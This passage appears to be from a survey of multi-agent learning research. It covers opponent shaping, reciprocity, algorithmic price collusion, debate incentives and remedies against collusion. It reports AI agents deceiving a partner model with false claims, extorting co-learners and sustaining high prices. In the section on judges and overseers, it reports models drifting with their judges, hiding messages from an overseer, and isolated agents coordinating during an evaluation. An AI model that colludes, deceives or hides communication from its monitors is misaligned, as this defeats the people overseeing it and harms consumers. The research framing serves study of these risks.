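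Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a frozen opponent. A 7B Qwen agent learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that the larger model would give up coins it should have kept. On average over eight runs, new agents trained against frozen advantage-alignment agents found no such exploit and learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence of robustness than play against a fixed defector, though it doesn't rule out an exploit that GRPO failed to find.

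Without the alignment term, every run became greedy, even with the stored earlier versions. Keeping the term but removing the stored versions lowered rewards in the game with hats, books and balls from about 111 to 83, the greedy level, but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. Two of the eight main runs still ended in greedy play. Three runs with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text, although Piche and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings for that model.

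These results complicate a claim by Weis and colleagues, who expect their approach to scale because language models already adapt to what is in their context. Piche and colleagues' models had that ability but still became greedy when trained against their own current and earlier versions. Those versions may have been too similar to replace a pool of random strategies, so the experiments don't directly test the Google recipe.

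### One language model extorting another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) showed that language models can exploit each other's learning. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One agent, the ordinary learner, updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. Its training therefore rewarded it for effects on the other agent's learning that took several games to appear.

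In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated some of the time while its partner cooperated, then slowly withdrew its cooperation. By the end, the learner would have earned more by always defecting, but it had probably almost stopped trying it. LIO's recipient in the asymmetric Escape Room got stuck in the same way. The shaper did about equally well whether its partner initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time.

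Shaping helped both agents in the stag hunt, where hunting stag pays most but only if both do it. Their rewards rose from an average of 1.30 each to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also obtained mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but by changing the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. Since each pair contained only one shaper, the experiments support the extortion stage of the Google account but don't show that mutual extortion leads language models to cooperate.

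### Reciprocity without access to the other's reward

In October 2026, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, proposed a way to reciprocate without seeing the co-player's reward. The agent estimates the co-player's return by imagining itself in the other's position. Let $Q_i(a_i, a_j)$ be the return agent $i$ expects when it chooses $a_i$ and the co-player chooses $a_j$. If the agent predicts that the co-player will respond with $\hat a_j$, its cooperative policy maximises

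$$Q_i^C = Q_i(a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(\hat a_j, a_i)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this approximates a team reward and shares its weakness. In the prisoner's dilemma used to test it, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Against a defector, the summed reward is $0 + 4 = 4$ for cooperating and $1 + 1 = 2$ for defecting, so the agent keeps cooperating. Against a learner trained with PPO, this agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

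Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second policy that subtracts the $\alpha$ term, and added a rule for switching between the two:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is how much worse the co-player's move was for the agent than the move the agent expected from a cooperator. When $G_t$ passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a set number of steps, then resets $G_t$ to zero and cooperates again. If $\delta_t$ is 3 for each defection and the threshold is 5, the second defection in a row triggers punishment.

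With this rule, the same kind of PPO learner came to cooperate. The pair's total reward reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The total was the same whether the agent had finished training beforehand or was still learning both policies. In a repeated stag hunt, the total was also close to the maximum.

The switching rule did less well in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player river game in which an agent can also zap the other out of play for a few steps. Pairs of PPO agents averaged 14. With a PPO partner, the switching agent averaged 16 and an agent that only cooperated averaged 18. These averages vary too much between runs to rank the agents reliably, but the switching agent attempted far more zaps, which doesn't help when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

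In this method, people write the rule for reciprocating, but cooperation emerges from the PPO learner's training. The agent benefits from putting itself in its co-player's place only if the two have similar goals. The method worked when the two agents' payoffs differed in size but were ranked in the same order. If the co-player preferred dirty rivers, the agent would presumably misjudge what counts as help.

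### Conditions for emergence

The experiments point to five conditions for coupling through behaviour, but the evidence for some is much weaker than for others.

Cooperation without reward transfer requires repeated interaction, because without a later round a co-player can't return a favour or punish a defection. Future rewards must also carry enough weight, as the inequality $2\gamma d > 1$ shows. The need for repetition is supported mainly by theory, since all these experiments used repeated games.

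**Observable actions.** In matrix games, each agent sees every move the other makes. In the hidden-gifts task described earlier, the partner couldn't see who had left the key, so it couldn't reciprocate.

**Agents that adapt.** An agent gains nothing by treating a co-player well if the co-player behaves the same however it is treated. Piche and colleagues' learner cooperated with agents that retaliated but exploited GPT-OSS-120B, which kept accepting its misleading proposals. An agent that adapts can also be extorted, so it needs some way to resist unfair terms.

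Removing the fixed strategies from the Google experiment ended cooperation. Piche and colleagues' stored versions helped in one game, but only together with the alignment term, so varied co-players aren't sufficient by themselves.

**Enough exploration.** Agents can't learn that cooperation pays if they never try it. Duque and colleagues cite a result by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues on Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. When the initial estimates were too high and the learners played against themselves, they found Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. High initial estimates encourage a learner to keep trying an action until experience lowers its value. This is the most direct evidence for the condition, because Weis and colleagues didn't test exploration separately. (Between rival sellers, the same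 cooperation would be collusion.)

### When agents don't know how aligned they are

The payoffs in the matrix games above never change, so agents can learn whether cooperation is worthwhile. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) removes that certainty. Two agents each have 4 coins to keep or invest. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor $f$ and divides the result equally, so an agent that invests gives up 4 coins and adds $2f$ coins to each agent's payoff. Investing is in an agent's own interest when $f$ is above 2, and the game is a social dilemma when $f$ is between 1 and 2.

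During training, $f$ varied between 0.5 and 3.5. In the uncertain version, each agent saw the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative:

| | Exact $f$ | Noisy $f$ | Noisy $f$ with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 1.5$ | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| $f = 3.5$ | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The fall at 3.5 is the clearer failure, because investing there is best for each agent whatever the other does. An error of 2 is large relative to a range of 3, so an agent can infer little from an observation about which game it is playing. The gain from investing, $2f - 4$, averages zero over the whole range, so an agent has little reason to choose either way.

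At a factor of 1.5, defection is each agent's best choice even with exact information. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the high initial cooperation may have spilled over from games with larger factors, or that the learning method hadn't reached the equilibrium. Part of the fall in cooperation may therefore come from agents learning to follow their own interests.

The reputation system gave each agent a good or bad label that its partner could see. An agent earned a good label by cooperating with partners labeled good and defecting against those labeled bad. This restored some of the lost cooperation, which supports making conduct observable even when incentives are unclear.

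But a norm can also encourage cooperation where cooperating does harm. When 90 per cent of the agents were programmed to follow the norm, cooperation reached 0.98 at $f = 1.5$ and 1.00 at $f = 3.5$, but also 0.45 at $f = 0.5$, where investing coins destroys half of them.

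## Rewards that set agents against each other, and collusion

Sometimes a designer doesn't want agents to cooperate. A model that checks another model's work is useless if the two collude to hide mistakes. Shoppers pay more when rival sellers stop competing.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether cooperation is desirable:

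| Failure | Agents' goals | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate | Two agents cover small targets when a joint one is worth more |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | They fail to cooperate | Agents exhaust a shared supply of apples |
| Collusion | Usually partly opposed | They cooperate at someone else's expense | Rival sellers keep prices high |

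Coupling rewards to prevent conflict between agents can cause collusion. A team reward ends the conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, but two sellers trained on their combined profit would learn to charge the monopoly price.

### Opposed rewards

Under negative coupling, one agent's gain lowers another's training reward. The most familiar example is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself in a game that one side must lose. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the game stays challenging. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 this way.

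In debate, two language models defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, which helps a judge who knows less than either of them. In solver and verifier training, one model answers questions and the other looks for errors. The verifier needs a reward for correct verdicts, because a verifier that gained whenever the solver lost would reject correct answers too. Both models gain when a correct answer passes, so their rewards are only partly opposed.

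Suppose two debaters can each criticise the other's answer or stay silent, and both receive a bonus $b$ if neither criticises:

| | B criticises | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A criticises** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **A stays silent** | −1, 1 | $b$, $b$ |

With $b = 0$ the game is zero-sum, so no deal can make both debaters better off. Each debater also does better by criticising, whatever the other does.

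A designer can add a bonus by accident, for example by penalising long debates. With a bonus of $b = 0.1$, both debaters prefer mutual silence to mutual criticism. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in which the designer wants both agents to defect by criticising each other.

In a single round they still will. If B stays silent with probability $q$, the gradient on A's probability of silence is $bq - 1$, which is negative for any bonus below 1. In repeated play, though, each debater can stay silent until the other criticises and then criticise forever. Keeping the deal earns $b$ every round, while breaking it earns 1 once. If future rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per round, the deal holds when

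$$\gamma \geq 1 - b$$

At $\gamma = 0.96$, a bonus of 0.04 is enough.

Repeating a strictly zero-sum game can't make both agents better off if they discount the future equally, but it can if their discount factors differ. Suppose the winner of each round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. A deliberately loses one round, and B deliberately loses the next two. A's discounted total is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71, and B's is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so both gain.

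### Using disagreement to reveal bias

An agent's reward can also depend on how far its action is from another agent's. In the theoretical paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (September 2026), Bergemann, Koh and Morris use such rewards to correct two agents whose biases the designer can't see.

Both agents observe a number $\theta$, and each agent $i$ then chooses a number $a_i$. The human wants both choices to equal $\theta$, but agent $i$ prefers $\theta + b_i$, where $b_i$ is its bias. The human doesn't know either bias but knows the curve that links them, $b_2 = f(b_1)$. The curve slopes downwards through the origin, so the biases have opposite signs. Each agent receives an added reward that depends on the gap $D = a_2 - a_1$.

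In the simplest case the biases are equal and opposite. The general formula then reduces to the same penalty for both agents:

$$r = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\eta} - 1\right) D^2$$

The designer chooses $\eta$, and a smaller value makes the penalty for disagreement larger. Suppose $\theta$ is 10 and the biases are +1 and −1. The human's loss is the sum of the squared errors. Without the penalty, the agents choose 11 and 9, and the loss is 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, they choose 10.1 and 9.9, and the loss falls to 0.02.

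For any curve of this kind, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, where

$$D = \eta\,(b_2 - b_1), \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\eta^2}{2}(b_2 - b_1)^2$$

Dividing the gap by $\eta$ gives the difference between the biases. Only one point on the curve has that difference, so the gap determines both biases, and the rewards depend on the gap in a way that cancels them. The designer can make the loss arbitrarily small by lowering $\eta$.

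The proof requires the designer to know the curve. If the designer assumes equal and opposite biases but they are actually +1 and −0.5, both agents end up near $\theta + 0.25$ however small $\eta$ is. Under the same penalty rule, two agents with identical biases would give the same wrong answer and incur no penalty. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a known curve and leave that case open. Training could also change the biases, so a curve measured beforehand might no longer apply.

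The result also covers only two agents and assumes that they play the equilibrium, which learners may not reach. If both agents in the example follow their own gradients with step size $\alpha$, each update multiplies the gap's distance from its equilibrium value by $1 - 2\alpha/\eta$. When $\alpha$ is larger than $\eta$, the gap swings more widely with every update, so a smaller loss requires smaller training steps.

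### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Agents can also develop unwanted coupling. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing sellers that learned to set prices by Q-learning. Each maximised only its own profit, yet prices settled well above the competitive level.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Each seller had a cost of 1 per unit and chose among 15 prices after seeing both sellers' previous prices. The competitive price, the equilibrium of a single round, was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.93. After two million steps, the average price was about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

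Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period, its rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same recovery in 98 per cent of their pairs. This looks like the reciprocity described in the previous section, except that here customers pay higher prices because of it.

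But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the trained sellers and tested them further, three results counted against punishment:

- When they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival also cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A friendly move provoked the same kind of reaction as an undercut.
- When they paired sellers from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67 per cent of the way to the monopoly price to 13 per cent.
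- A single price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised a seller's profit by an average of 17.5 per cent.

They conclude that high prices survived because the sellers never tried the profitable deviation. But the 17.5 per cent gain is against a rival that has stopped learning, and a rival that is still learning might adapt and reduce it.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the usual names for the two explanations, calling collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices and "spurious" if the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners that explore enough don't collude at all. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a proof that collusion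 also disappears if the algorithms update their estimates for all prices instead of only the price they charged. Both findings fit the spurious explanation better.

The evidence is less clear on what happens when sellers meet new rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), high prices disappeared when sellers faced rivals they hadn't trained with, and didn't return with further learning. But when Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers new rivals and let them keep learning, the sellers' extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the possible gain and then partly recovered. Changing a seller's rival may therefore lower prices only temporarily.

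### How far the results carry to real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that margins didn't change significantly when only one station adopted an algorithm, but rose gradually when its competitors did too. One would expect this if the algorithms were learning to respond to each other, but higher margins alone can't show what they learned.

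The simulations are weak evidence about how common such collusion is. Calvano's simulated sellers needed the equivalent of dozens of years to learn their prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls Q-learning impractical for learning in live markets, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that companies use it widely. A company could train its seller in a simulator first, but the re-pairing results suggest that it might stop charging high prices when it meets an unfamiliar rival.

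Real competitors also use different software from one another. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment that paired a Q-learner with a faster learner based on a neural network. The faster learner exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it.

Some of these objections may weaken as pricing software improves. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a survey in which 27 per cent of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms were self-learning. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learners, though only in some runs.

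High prices also don't prove collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word only when several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. The petrol results suggest such a case, and the simulations show that collusion can arise without a shared reward, but neither shows that self-learning sellers usually collude.

### Language-model sellers

Language models can set prices without years of practice in a market. Sara Fish and colleagues tested whether these models would keep prices high without being told to. The researchers claim to be the first to study this experimentally, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Their language-model sellers sustained prices above the competitive level when the products differed.

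In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested a harder case, in which two sellers offered identical products and the cheaper one made all the sales. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly drove prices down to near cost. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 were competitive after ten million periods. UCB, which favours options it has tried less often, was the main exception. When it played itself, prices stayed at 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

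The language-model sellers' pricing depended on how the researchers deployed them. Sellers that saw the full history of both sides' prices and set one price each period kept prices high. Sellers that received a summary of past results and chose a probability for each possible price, updating only every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices. In some mixed markets, one seller held a high price and occasionally lowered it to win some sales, while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both could keep charging more than cost.

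The sellers were off-the-shelf models with goals written in their prompts, and they received no training reward from the market. Each seller adjusted to the other using only the record of play, much as Weis and colleagues' agents did within a game. Whether prices stayed high depended partly on what that record contained and how often a seller could act on it. A regulator who inspected only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

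*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which other language-model sellers, simulated as firms with a lasting memory, divided several product markets between them without communicating.

### Judges and overseers

Zhang warns that a verifier from the same model family as the agents it scores can drift with them until its reward carries no useful information.

Suppose a solver and its judge both tend to accept a certain kind of faulty proof. Each time the judge accepts one, training makes the solver more likely to write another. If the judge then trains on answers it has approved, it becomes more confident in the same mistake. Like colluding sellers, both models gain reward while harming the people who rely on them, though neither needs to plan a deception.

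Zhang doesn't report measurements of how often or how fast this happens. Most of the survey's remedies are tests that detect the drift but don't prevent it. One exception is CriticLean, which trains a critic against Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean's results don't shift with the solver's behavior, but it can check only claims that someone can state formally.

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one model to oversee or challenge another. Hammond and colleagues point out that these proposals depend on the models having different objectives, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the proposals still work when models collude. They note that Eric Drexler expects that designers can prevent collusion by restricting communication, training data and objectives.

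Restricting communication may be difficult when models exchange ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model had to hide a message in harmless-looking text so that a partner could read it but an equally capable overseer couldn't. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old. The researchers told the models to hide the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do so without being told.

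METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation. No shared reward is publicly known to have played a part. The case belongs under collusion because the agents cooperated even though their overseers had meant to keep them apart.

### Penalising each failure separately

Hammond and colleagues found few proposed remedies for collusion, and most of those apply only to markets. In financial markets, for example, a larger minimum price step can make collusion harder. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, proposed a more general remedy in May, which is to measure each kind of failure and subtract it from an agent's reward:

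$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

Here $u$ is the agent's payoff, $e$ is how much hostile opponents gain at its expense, $c$ is how often the agent joins a willing partner in harmful coordination, and $x$ is the harm to others. The designer sets the three weights by hand for each game.

They tested the method on two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 4B, after first fine-tuning both on example games. The results were mixed:

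- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, hostile opponents' lead over Qwen fell from 5.00 to 1.25 points a round. Their lead over Gemma was the same before and after training (0.703 in the results table, though the caption gives 0.625).
- In a three-card version of poker, opponents' advantage over Qwen fell to zero partway through training but finished at 0.85, above the untrained model's 0.71.
- In negotiation, the main results use a different version of the game for each model. When the models swapped versions, both finished with worse safety scores than they had before any training.

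These experiments can't show whether the penalties work. Arumugam and colleagues didn't compare their models with ones trained on payoff alone, and none of their tables reports the collusion rate. Qwen's improvement in the prisoner's dilemma could have come from ordinary training, since its regular opponents included strategies that retaliate.

The penalties may not have affected training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so a penalty that is the same for every attempt cancels out. For example, if two attempts earn 3 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from both still leaves them one point above and one point below the average.

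Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they avoid it by measuring exploitability separately for each attempt. But their step-by-step procedure applies a single penalty to every attempt, so either the published code differs from the procedure or the penalties cancel. Separate measurements wouldn't be enough if they came from side games against hostile opponents. The result of a side game doesn't depend on the moves in the attempt the agent learns from, so it would only add noise. For the penalty to work, the agent would also have to learn from its moves in the side games.

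Even a corrected version would need someone to decide which cooperation is harmful. Two bidders that both bid low in an auction behave much like two agents that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gives up a chance to gain at the other's expense, but the low bids hurt the seller. In a small game, the designer can work out in advance which cooperation does harm. To penalise collusion between pricing agents, however, the designer would need to know what the competitive price would have been, which nobody observes in a real market.
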